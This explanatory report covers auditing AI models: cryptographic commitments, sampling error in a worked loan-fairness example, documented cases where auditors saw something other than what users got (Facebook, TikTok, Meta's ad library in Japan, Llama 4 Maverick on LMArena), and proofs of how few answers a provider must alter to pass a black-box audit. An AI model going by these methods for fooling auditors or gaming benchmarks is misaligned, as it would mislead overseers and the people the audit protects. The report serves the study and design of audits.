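# Auditing AI models without binding commitments: what black-box and data-sharing audits can and cannot guarantee

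## What is a model audit, and what would bind the provider to the model it shows?

In a model audit, an outside party tests whether a claim about an AI model is true. The claim might be that a bank's lending model approves men and women at similar rates, or that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more generally. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and so assures others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An AI model is usually a file on the company's own servers, and the company decides what an outside auditor can access.

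The company that owns or runs the model is the *provider*, and the outside party is the *auditor*. Whatever answers the auditor's test questions, or whatever file the provider hands over, is the *audited model*. Whatever answers real users is the *deployed model*. Readers of an audit report want to know about the deployed model, while the auditor's evidence all comes from the audited one. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, build this into their mathematics, with one symbol for the model behind the audit interface and another for the model in production. (Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair to an auditor without changing what users get.)

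The deployed model also includes more than its weights, the numbers that training produces. A lending model typically computes a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no. Changing the cut-off changes the approval rates even if the weights stay the same. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) therefore counts input preparation and the cut-off as part of the model it audits. Commercial language models have more such parts. Brundage and colleagues list several things besides the weights that an auditor may want access to: the system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message), the routing rules that decide which of several models answers, and the production version with all its safety measures.

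### What the auditor gets to see

In a *black-box audit*, the auditor sends inputs to the model and sees only the outputs. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party evaluations still worked this way in January 2026.

In a *data-sharing audit*, the auditor may never query the model. The provider supplies records of past decisions, a dataset, or explanations of individual decisions, and the auditor computes a result from them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider category, "outside-the-box" access, which also includes source code, documentation and the findings of the provider's internal tests.

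The provider can instead give the auditor the model's weights. With this full, or white-box, access, the auditor can read every weight, observe the model's internal activity as it runs, and train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. Grey-box access falls in between. For instance, the auditor might also see the probability that the model gives to each possible output. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. But even an auditor who has examined every weight can still not know whether the provider is serving customers the same model.

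### A worked example: 400 loan applicants

Suppose that a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and that an auditor sends it 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups of people. These 400 are the *audit set*. The model approves 120 applicants in group A, or 60%, and 90 in group B, or 45%. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

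gap = 120/200 − 90/200 = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple decision rule. The provider passes if the gap on the audit set, whichever group it favours, is no larger than the tolerance. Otherwise, the auditor flags the provider as unfair. The tolerance in this example is 0.05, and the lender fails because its gap is larger.

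Garcia Bourrée and colleagues instead divide one approval rate by the other and require at least 80%, following a rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Here 0.45/0.60 is 75%, so the lender fails on that measure too. An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing who would have repaid. Comparing true-positive rates (the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves) requires that knowledge and a larger sample, about 1.6 times as many people in an income-prediction example from *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023). However, the lender could close the gap in approval rates by refusing more people in group A, which would help nobody in group B. Ceross and Zhu make the same point about gaps in error rates and ask auditors to report each group's figures beside the difference.

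Assume now that the provider is honest and that all 400 answers come straight from the deployed model. The auditor still has only 400 applicants out of a much larger population, and a different 400 would have given a somewhat different gap. The size of this sampling error follows from a standard formula, which Singh and colleagues set out. For a group of *n* people with approval rate *p*, the variance of the measured rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variances of the two groups add up, and the square root of the sum is the standard error of the gap:

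√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.049

The 95% interval is 0.15 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.05 to 0.25. An auditor who builds intervals this way will capture the true gap in roughly 95 of 100 audits.

The permitted gap is almost exactly at the lower end of the confidence interval. To test whether the true gap exceeds 0.05, the auditor divides the excess, 0.10, by the standard error and gets 2.03, just above the customary threshold of 1.96. With one fewer approval in group A, 119 instead of 120, the result would have been 1.92, and the auditor could not have claimed, by this test, that the lender was over the limit. The sample of 400 applicants is rather small. By the formula of Singh and colleagues, an auditor needs about 765 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.15. With 400, the chance is only slightly better than one in two.

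An audit can flag a fair lender by chance. If the model treats both groups exactly alike and approves about half of each, the auditor would still measure a gap above 0.05 in roughly three audits out of ten, and would flag the lender under the plain pass-or-fail rule. Ceross and Zhu explain why small gaps tend to look larger than they are. Chance differences in favour of A and of B would cancel out on average, but not if the auditor records only the size of the gap and ignores which group it favours. In their example, both groups have a true rate of 50%, the auditor tests 500 people from one and 2,000 from the other, and the average measured gap is about 2 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

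Sampling error can also make a lender that breaks the limit look compliant. If the auditor measured a gap of exactly zero on 400 applicants, the 95% interval would still extend almost 0.10 in either direction, twice the permitted gap. Narrowing it to 0.05 either way would take about 1,530 applicants, even if the measured gap were still zero. Singh and colleagues note that an outside auditor usually sets up the test so that a positive result means "unfair", whereas a company that wants to demonstrate fairness should reverse the test so that a positive result means "fair". Failing to show that the lender breaks the limit is much weaker evidence of compliance than showing that it stays within it.

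### What a commitment is

Testing more applicants would narrow the interval, but it would not show whether the 400 answers came from the deployed model, an uncertainty that has no standard error.

In cryptography, a *commitment* is a short string that a party publishes to bind itself to a file without revealing it. Nobody can later pass off another file as the original. Crépeau, in *Commitment*, compares it to a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the paper inside without opening the envelope or change what is on it.

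A binding commitment usually relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a US federal standard, specifies several such functions. NIST calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest, or find an input that produces a given digest. Any change to the input will almost certainly change the digest.

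To use one, the lender could put everything that decides an application into a single file: the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, and the cut-off. If it left out the cut-off, it could change its approval rates later without violating the commitment. The lender then draws a long random number, hashes the file and the number together, and publishes the digest. In a dispute, it shows the file and the number to the auditor or a court, who recompute the digest and compare it with the published one.

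*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) requires any commitment to a model to be binding and hiding. *Binding* means that the provider cannot feasibly open the same string to two different files. The hash function ensures this here, because a lender who wanted to swap models would have to find a second input with the same digest. *Hiding* means that the string reveals nothing about the file, so the lender can publish it without helping a competitor.

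The random number is there to keep the model hidden. Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, point out that anyone who holds the bare digest of a file can test guesses against it. If the lender's model were a simple scorecard with a few thousand plausible settings, a competitor could hash them all and look for the match. With the random number mixed in, the competitor would have to guess that too. Even this recipe needs a further assumption, because, as Halevi and Micali observe, a function could make collisions infeasible to find and still leak some bits of its input. They give a slightly more elaborate construction that they prove secure without the extra assumption. Lecture notes from Stanford University take the more common route and treat the hash as if it were a truly random function, in which case the simple recipe both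 hides and binds.

Without a commitment, the auditor's report describes the behaviour of whatever answered 400 questions on a certain day. If a refused applicant complains a year later, the lender can produce any file and call it the audited model, and the auditor may have nothing to compare it with. Luck and colleagues describe an insurance company that passes an audit of the model it uses to approve or deny claims. Its customers then have no assurance that the company still uses that model.

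A commitment alone does not stop the provider from using a different model to handle the applications. Tying each decision to the committed file requires an additional mechanism, such as a zero-knowledge proof (a proof that a computation on hidden data was correct, which reveals nothing else about the data) or attestation (a signed statement from a secure chip about the code and files it has loaded).

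### Four questions to keep apart

One question is whether the audited model is the deployed one. In the lender's case, was the model that approved 120 people in one group and 90 in the other also deciding on real customers that week? Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that an audit through a single interface "concludes on the compliance of the interface, not the platform". They treat fairness and honesty as separate findings because a fair provider may still doctor its answers, and because a regulator would want to respond differently to discrimination than to its concealment.

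An audit's findings may not stay true, because providers retrain and adjust their models all the time. Ceross and Zhu cite a clinical study in which updates sometimes narrowed the performance gaps between groups, sometimes widened them and sometimes left them unchanged. If the auditor sent the same 400 applications after an update and received the same 400 answers, that would not prove the model was the same. As Ceross and Zhu note, agreement on an audit sample does not establish that two models are identical, and only the provider's records of the model can do that. Brundage and colleagues warn that, for the most capable AI systems, a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every audit report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold.

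*Are the test data representative?* The interval from 0.05 to 0.25 applies to the population from which the auditor drew the 400 applicants. If they all came from city branches, it may not hold for the lender's rural customers. Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population first and, if they cannot sample it at random, to limit their conclusions to the people they sampled. Even a random sample can give misleading results if the provider sees it early enough to prepare the model for it. Luck and colleagues therefore ask for test data that are independent of both the model and its training data, which in practice means that the provider has to commit to a model before it sees the test data.

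Whether the supplied records are true matters most when the auditor works from the provider's own data. Suppose the lender sends a spreadsheet of 400 past decisions instead of opening an interface. The spreadsheet shows 104 approvals in group A and 96 in group B, and the auditor correctly calculates a gap of 0.04, which is within the limit. Nobody can tell from the spreadsheet whether those 400 people applied or whether they received the decisions listed. A commitment to the spreadsheet would keep the lender from editing the entries afterwards, but it would not help the auditor detect entries that were false to begin with.

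## Have auditors been shown something different from what users got?

Auditors have been shown something different from what users got several times, for varying reasons, and in most cases nobody has established that the company intended to deceive. Nearly all the well-documented cases come from social media, where researchers and regulators work with data the platform supplies, so most are closer to data-sharing audits than to black-box ones. Most involve Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

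### An error in Facebook's data for researchers

Facebook shared data with academics through a programme called Social Science One. The main dataset covered web links posted on Facebook and gave the number of users who had viewed, clicked or shared each one, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning. Many of the academics used it to study misinformation.

In September 2021, Facebook announced that the US part of the dataset was wrong. The company had left out every user whose political leaning it could not detect, about half of its US users. Craig Timberg reported the mistake in *The Washington Post*. By then, researchers had worked with the data for about two years (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Some said they had lost months of work and that doctoral degrees were at risk.

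Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the flaw. Engadget reported that he compared the researchers' dataset with the Widely Viewed Content Report Facebook had published that August, and the two did not match. Facebook apologised and blamed a "technical error". ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a spokeswoman who said the company had "proactively" told the affected partners. Facebook also said the data for other countries were accurate.

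Smith reports that one researcher suspected Facebook of undermining the research on purpose. Later evidence suggests otherwise, because the error made Facebook look worse than it was. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis after Facebook corrected the dataset. Fake news's share of clicks in December 2018 fell from 10% in the faulty version to 7% in the corrected one.

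Even 7% was far too high for Facebook as a whole. In a representative sample from Nielsen, a market research company, the figure was 2.5%. Allen and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to a rule researchers already knew about, which limited the dataset to links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times. Among links that people view, fake news is more likely than other material to be shared publicly, so the dataset overrepresented it. In this case, the known rule distorted the result more than the hidden error did.

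Some studies were harder to repair. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had already published a paper based on the faulty data. They added a note saying that the paper as written described only the half of US users who had a political-affinity score, and that the way these people used Facebook might have affected the findings.

### A change to Facebook's feed during the 2020 election study

Guess and colleagues ran an experiment with Meta's cooperation and published it in *Science* in 2023. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a randomly chosen group of Facebook users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. A control group kept the normal feed, ordered by an algorithm. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm reduced users' exposure to misinformation.

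But the algorithm changed during the experiment. Around the US presidential election, Meta introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary changes to the feed meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. A reader could easily mistake the result for a finding about Facebook's ordinary algorithm, but the control group spent much of the experiment with an emergency version.

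To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues counted views of news from more than a thousand outlets over about a year. From election day, 3 November 2020, until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than before.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59. If the emergency measures had reduced the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. The ordinary algorithm would then have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less, which is about half the published effect. The calculation is rough because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and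 colleagues add that a surge in election rumours may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

Some details of the measures are public because of a leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024), who helped write the memo, describes the 12 measures it covers. Under one, Facebook moved a post further down the feed the more likely its software rated the post to be hate speech or incitement. Others applied to posts with keywords about voter fraud and to publishers with low scores for news quality. Facebook withdrew the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and several others in December, then restored them after the attack on 6 January 2021. The control group therefore probably saw at least three versions of the algorithm in three months: the ordinary one, the emergency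 one, and one with some of the emergency measures removed. The timing and effects of most of the 63 measures are still not public.

*Is big tech harming society?* (Graham, 2024) reports that Meta told *Science* it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time. But Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, recalled that Facebook had announced the changes publicly and that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions. They replied that they had always compared against the algorithm in use during the study, and that their paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results.

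The argument was still going on in late 2025. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected the charge that recent research with platforms had given industry partners control over how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* responded with several complaints about industry control, including that Meta intentionally used the break-glass measures during data collection and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned them.

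Meta changed the feed intentionally, but the known purpose was to limit misinformation around an election, and the changes reached ordinary users as well as the people in the experiment. No public evidence shows that Meta made them to influence the study. The case is best described as a product change that the published paper did not make clear. The algorithm under study was the one users had until March 2021, when Meta went back to its earlier algorithm and the published result no longer described the deployed system.

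Researchers have little protection against this. Guess and colleagues registered their plans before they began, but platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knew about a study could therefore adjust its algorithm to improve its image.

### Posts missing from TikTok's and Instagram's research tools

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to publicly accessible data. TikTok does this mainly through a research API, an interface that lets researchers' programs request information about videos. It opened the API to European researchers in July 2023.

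*TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the API returned everything it should. The team started with about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that TikTok users had donated for research. At first the API returned nothing for 70,239 of them. It gave no reason, so the team used an automated program to check which videos were still on TikTok's public site.

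About 36% of the missing videos had been deleted or made private. The team got data for another 18% after repeated attempts. A software fault seems to have been partly responsible. When a request for 100 videos included some that were no longer public, the API sometimes left out public ones too. The remaining 46%, about one in eight of all the donated videos, were public on TikTok but unavailable through the API.

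TikTok's documentation explains some of these gaps. The API excludes videos by creators in Canada and by creators under 18, and new videos can take up to 48 hours to appear. The documentation did not explain why TikTok's own videos and almost 10,000 advertisements were missing. One of TikTok's missing videos was its chief executive's response to a proposed US ban, which had more than 30 million views. The team also found 163 accounts with at least five videos in the sample and no data for any of them. Ninety were listed as Canadian. Several of the other 73 also belonged to Canadian creators, although TikTok listed them under a different region, so the exclusion of Canadian creators may account for some of the seemingly unexplained gaps.

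In a second test, the team collected the first 100 videos on TikTok's German recommendation page every day for a week in May 2025. It then checked ten older videos by each of 339 creators. All ten were available for 69.3% of the creators. None were available for 1.5%, including the British newspaper *The Sun*.

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues sent TikTok examples and an advance copy of their report. TikTok agreed to a meeting but had not publicly explained the inconsistencies by the time they published. They say they are not accusing the company of anything, and their evidence would not support an accusation of deceit. The batch problem looks like a bug, and the Canadian exclusion is a stated policy. The advertisements and company videos were missing consistently, which looks more like the result of a rule, but nobody outside TikTok knows who made such a rule or why.

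The problem seems to extend beyond one platform. In *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) set up test accounts that behaved like users interested in politics. They recorded every post that TikTok recommended to one account before the 2024 US election and that Instagram recommended to another before the 2025 German election, more than 4,000 in total. When they requested the same posts through the official research tools, TikTok's tool returned about 75% of them and Meta's about 50%.

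Even for the posts that were available, much of the data was missing. TikTok's tool supplied 17% of the data fields that the platform sends to an ordinary user's browser, and Meta's supplied 42%. Many of these fields never appear on a user's screen, so a person would notice less of a difference than the percentages suggest. But an auditor may need them to work out why a post reached someone.

Published restrictions explain at least some of the missing posts. Meta's tool, for example, left out accounts with too few followers. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine exactly how much of the loss each rule caused because the rules overlap, and both companies have revised their definitions of public data several times since the posts were collected. The two test accounts also followed mainly political content, so the figures do not apply to each platform as a whole. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing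 Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, found more videos from 14 creators in the United States and Britain through TikTok's API than through either manual collection or commercial analytics tools, so an official interface can miss many posts and still be the most complete source a researcher has.

In 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached their duty to give researchers access. Meta disagreed and said its tools met the law's requirements, according to Castanet's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules*. TikTok said the transparency rules conflicted with EU privacy law and asked regulators how to reconcile them.

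### Scam advertisements in Japan

The clearest example of deliberate tailoring concerns Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the advertisements on its platforms. Regulators in Japan used it to look for scams, many of which misuse the names of celebrities. According to a 2025 report by Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, based on internal company documents and summarised by Godinot and colleagues, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that the regulators searched for. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. This let it avoid both a regulatory crackdown and the cost of verifying advertisers systematically.

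Meta did remove these advertisements, unlike a provider that invents answers, and some people in Japan presumably escaped a scam as a result. But it removed them mainly where the regulators were looking. Their searches turned up few scams, which could easily have misled them into concluding that there were few on the whole platform. The lender from the earlier example could do something similar if it recognised the auditor's 400 applicants and gave them fair decisions, including real loans, while treating everyone else as before.

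This makes the practice hard to catch. If the regulators had compared their search results with what users saw for the same celebrity names, the two would probably have matched. To catch it, the regulators would have needed search terms that Meta did not know about.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone could download. Meta advertised the model's high position on LMArena, where it had entered in second place. LMArena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. However, Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version developers could download.

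Meta's announcement mentioned only in small print that the leaderboard model differed from the downloadable one. People who tried both versions soon noticed that the leaderboard model wrote much longer answers and used many more emojis. LMArena responded that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as expected, and should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves, and tightened its rules. It also tested the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd.

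Meta said that it routinely experimented with custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. A Meta executive denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions.

Nobody disputes that Meta chose to submit a specially tuned model, but people disagree about whether it misled anyone, since the entry was labeled "experimental" and the small print was accurate. The label and small print hardly mattered to a developer who picked Maverick because of its rank, since the developer could not get the model that had earned that rank.

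### How the differences came to light

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that manipulation was detectable only when the auditor had a second source to compare with, and give TikTok's API and Meta's advertising system as examples. A second source helped in most of the cases above, but not always in the same way.

The TikTok and Instagram findings fit the claim best. Donated viewing histories, test accounts and visits to the public site all show what users got without relying on the research tools. Giglietto also compared two sources, but Facebook had produced both. The comparison exposed an accidental error, but a company that wanted to deceive researchers could have made the two sources agree.

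Bagchi and colleagues also depended on Meta, because their figures came from the Facebook links dataset, the same one that had once omitted half of the US users. The dataset helped them estimate the effect of the emergency measures, but they did not need it to learn that the measures existed, because *The Wall Street Journal* had described them in October 2020. For Maverick, the downloadable weights provided the comparison, although a careful reader of Meta's announcement could have spotted the difference without them. The Japanese case does not fit at all, because internal documents revealed it.

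"Manipulation" is also too strong a word for several of these cases. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues do not accuse TikTok of wrongdoing. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites Social Science One and the 2020 election study as examples of platforms that behaved differently during an audit. But the Social Science One dataset was faulty in a way that made Facebook look worse, and the feed in the election study also went to ordinary users. Both show that an audit can go wrong without anyone cheating. The Japanese case is much stronger evidence that companies cheat.

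These examples are not a reliable basis for estimating how often auditors are misled. Each case became public because someone had a second source, a leaked document or a line of small print. Without such evidence, an auditor would have had no reason to suspect anything, and the case would not be on the list.

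## What does a passed black-box test prove if the provider can alter its answers?

In most of the cases above, someone could check the official source against a second one. Suppose instead that the auditor has only the audit interface, which the provider built, and that the provider is willing to change its answers to pass.

### Why more questions do not help

In the 2026 revision of their paper on imperfect sources, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this auditor cannot detect any manipulation that brings the answers within the permitted limit. The provider knows the questions and what the auditor will calculate from the answers. It answers honestly if the deployed model would pass; otherwise, it looks for a set of answers that would pass and sends those. The auditor then calculates correctly, but from answers that don't represent the deployed model.

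A provider searching for answers that pass the audit would find none if every possible set of answers to the audit's questions broke the limit. But then even a perfectly fair provider would fail.

Suppose an auditor asks two lenders the same 400 questions. The first has a fair model and answers honestly, approving 110 people in group A and 104 in group B. The second has a model that strongly favours group A, but it sends the auditor the same answers as the first. Both lenders get the same verdict, whatever rule the auditor applies to those answers. Asking 4,000 questions wouldn't help, because the second lender could still send the same answers as the first.

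The second lender could produce its answers by retraining its model, adjusting the scores or overwriting individual decisions by hand. The auditor sees only the outputs, so every method amounts to changing some answers from no to yes or from yes to no. The proof therefore covers every method.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulate this with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave women the favourable prediction at 24% of the rate for men, far below the 80% that their fairness rule requires. Changing about 32% of the women's unfavourable predictions to favourable ones on the simulated audit interface was enough to raise the measured ratio above 80%. An auditor with no other source would then have declared the model fair, even though the manipulation was large and clumsy.

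### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the auditor has no second source and no expectations about what the right answers look like. The remedies in the next section (independent sources, private knowledge and hidden queries) mostly work by removing one of these limitations.

To alter its answers only for the auditor, the provider must be able to tell the auditor's questions from its customers'. A dedicated audit interface separates them automatically. In their 2025 paper on prior knowledge, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues go further and assume that the provider receives all the questions before it has to answer any. They present this as the worst case for the auditor, who also can't use earlier answers to choose later questions.

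A lender could pass the audit without looking at any of the questions by building a second model that treats both groups alike and connecting the audit interface to it. That model could still fail by chance, as any fair model could. Seeing all 400 applications before answering removes that risk and lets the lender change as few answers as possible.

To fake a pass, the provider must also be able to produce passing answers. This is easy for demographic parity because a lender can approve everyone, so a passed parity test doesn't show that the system has any particular ability. Accuracy is harder to fake because the provider needs the right answers. If a system passes a difficult mathematics test, something behind the interface could do the mathematics, even if it was a better model or a group of human mathematicians.

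Finally, the provider must alter its answers without the auditor noticing. An auditor might become suspicious if the lender approved a bankrupt applicant and refused a solvent one who was otherwise identical. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues rely on earlier research showing that a provider can make doctored answers look like those of a naturally fair model. The provider may not have to invent answers. In a case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the developer returns the model's real answer to a different input, chosen to make the switch hard to detect.

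### How many answers must the provider change?

Usually very few. Godinot and colleagues give a minimum for a provider that would otherwise fail:

altered answers ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

The true gap is the one that honest answers would have shown on the audit set, and the result is rounded up to a whole number. The proof is that changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by one divided by that group's size, so each change can close the gap by at most one divided by the size of the smaller group. The provider must change enough answers to cover the excess.

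In the running example, honest answers give a gap of 0.15, the limit is 0.05, and each group has 200 people:

(0.15 − 0.05) × 200 = 20

The lender has to change 20 of its 400 answers. It could, for instance, tell the auditor that it approves 20 people in group B whom it refuses. Group B's reported approvals would rise from 90 to 110, a rate of 55%, and the gap to group A's 60% would be exactly 0.05. Godinot and colleagues give a milder case, in which a provider with the same balanced audit set wants to hide a disparity of 0.01 and can do so by altering two answers.

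A larger audit set increases the number of answers the lender would have to change, but not the proportion. With 1,530 applicants, half from each group, that number is 77, which is still one in twenty.

The number of answers a lender must alter also depends on the pass rule. Under the 80% rule, the lender needs only six false approvals, because 96/120 is exactly 80%. If the auditor flags a lender only when the excess over 0.05 is statistically significant, one altered answer is enough, because the honest result was barely significant. Requiring strong evidence protects honest lenders from being flagged by chance, but it also lets dishonest lenders pass with fewer altered answers.

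Hiding the gap is even easier when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose group B makes up 10% of the population, and the auditor's sample of 400 applicants has 360 people from group A and 40 from group B, with the same approval rates as before. Each changed answer in group B now moves that group's rate by 2.5 percentage points instead of half a point. Four false approvals raise the rate from 45% (18 of 40) to 55% (22 of 40), and the lender passes. Changing answers in group A instead would take 36 changes. An auditor who can choose the applicants should therefore take equal numbers from both groups. This also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the gap is about 0.049 with equal groups and 0.083 with the 360–40 split.

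Godinot and colleagues apply the formula to models they trained on real datasets, for a provider that wants to hide half of its gap.

| Dataset and groups compared | True gap | Answers in the audit set | Answers to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 0.028 | 6,750 | 38 |
| COMPAS (reoffending by US defendants), by gender | 0.148 | 1,389 | 20 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.164 | 1,389 | 39 |
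| HateDay (hate speech on Twitter), by language | 0.008 | 18,225 | 7 |

The HateDay figure is less alarming than it looks because the gap was small to begin with. Half of it is 0.4 percentage points, and the smaller group makes up only about 8% of the data. The COMPAS figures are more worrying because a provider could conceal a difference of seven or eight percentage points by changing fewer than 3% of its answers.

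All these numbers are minimums for a provider that can overwrite any answer. Godinot and colleagues consider this ability realistic because a provider can patch its outputs without retraining the model. A provider that had to train a new model to alter its answers might need to change more of them.

### Questions that survive a change of model

A provider can also answer every question honestly and then change its model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask whether an auditor could choose questions that keep its estimate accurate after such a change. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a chosen error of the true gap for every model the provider could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers.

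This depends on three conditions. The company must be consistent, so if it has approved an application once, it must approve the same application again. The auditor must know what class of model the company uses, such as linear scoring formulas, but doesn't need to know which model in that class it is. Yan and Zhang also assume that the auditor knows the population well enough to calculate the gap of any given model.

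For example, suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches a cut-off, a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The auditor knows this rule but not the cut-off. The auditor first asks whether the lender would approve an applicant with a score of 500. A yes means the cut-off is 500 or lower, and a no means it is higher. The auditor then asks about the middle of the remaining range, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find the cut-off. Because the auditor also knows how scores are distributed in each group, it can then calculate the gap between groups. The lender cannot switch to a different cut-off without contradicting one of its answers.

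The auditor can often stop sooner. If the cut-offs that still fit the answers run from 612 to 640, and all of them give gaps between 0.03 and 0.05, the auditor can report 0.04 without knowing which cut-off the lender uses, and be wrong by at most 0.01. Yan and Zhang's stopping rule is to keep asking until all the models that fit the answers have nearly the same gap, then report the midpoint.

Random sampling can give an accurate estimate without protecting against later changes to the model's decisions. In an example from Yan and Zhang, a company refuses everyone in one group, so the gap in approval rates between the two groups depends only on the rate in the other. Suppose that other group has 800 people and the company's class of models can produce any pattern of decisions on them. The auditor asks about 400 of them at random and finds 60% approved. The true rate at that moment is almost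 certainly within five percentage points of 60%, but the company has promised nothing about the other 400 people. It could later refuse them all, lowering the group's rate to 30%, or approve them all, raising it to 80%, without changing any audited answer.

Yan and Zhang also describe a strategy for choosing questions that needs the fewest questions in the worst case of any deterministic strategy. At each step, the auditor assumes every possible question would get its least helpful answer, and picks the one that would leave the fewest questions still to ask. But they show that even approximating the number of questions this strategy needs is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. Their practical alternative starts from a guess at the company's model. It searches for two models that agree with the guess on all the questions so far but have clearly different gaps, then adds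 questions that would tell them apart. In their experiments, this narrowed the range of possible gaps more than random sampling did with the same number of questions.

### A commitment to answers, not to a model

The consistency rule is itself a weak commitment. In an earlier paper, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) write that a platform that returns an output "commits to this value". The rule fixes only 400 of the lender's decisions, whereas a published digest of its model file would fix its decision on every possible application, including those the auditor never thought of.

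The rule also has no cryptography to enforce it, so the auditor has to keep the answers and ask again later. Asking again through the audit interface would test only the interface, because a lender could store the 400 answers in a table, return them whenever the auditor asked, and decide all other applications however it liked. The rule works only if the auditor can submit the same applications to the deployed model. Even then, it would also catch honest providers, because an ordinary update may change a few of the 400 decisions.

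If the deployed model obeys the rule, the guarantee is strong because it covers every model in the declared class that fits the answers. It would hold even if the lender had shown the auditor a different model, as long as the deployed model belonged to that class and gave the same answers to the same questions.

How much freedom does the rule leave if the class is unrestricted? Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far the gap can grow after an audit while every audited answer stays the same. They count the people whose decisions the company could change to widen the gap: those it refuses in the favoured group and those it approves in the other. The increase that the company can always achieve is at least

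(number of such people − number of questions) / size of the larger group

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 5,000 in each group, and approves 52% of group A and 48% of group B. It passes honestly because its gap of 0.04 is within the limit. It could widen the gap by approving any of the 2,400 people it refuses in group A or refusing any of the 2,400 it approves in group B. If the auditor asks 400 questions, the guaranteed increase is (4,800 − 400)/5,000, or 0.88, which would take the gap to 0.92.

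That figure assumes that every question the auditor asks is about one of those 4,800 people. An ordinary random sample of 200 from each group would include only about 192 of them. The lender could then approve 98% of group A and 2% of group B, a gap of 0.96, without changing any audited answer.

The ideal auditor's sample would also be useless for estimating the lender's actual approval rates, because it would consist entirely of refusals in group A and approvals in group B. Verma and colleagues show that if the audit set must also give a reasonable estimate of the gap between the groups, the auditor can block fewer of the changes that matter, which leaves the company freer to make them.

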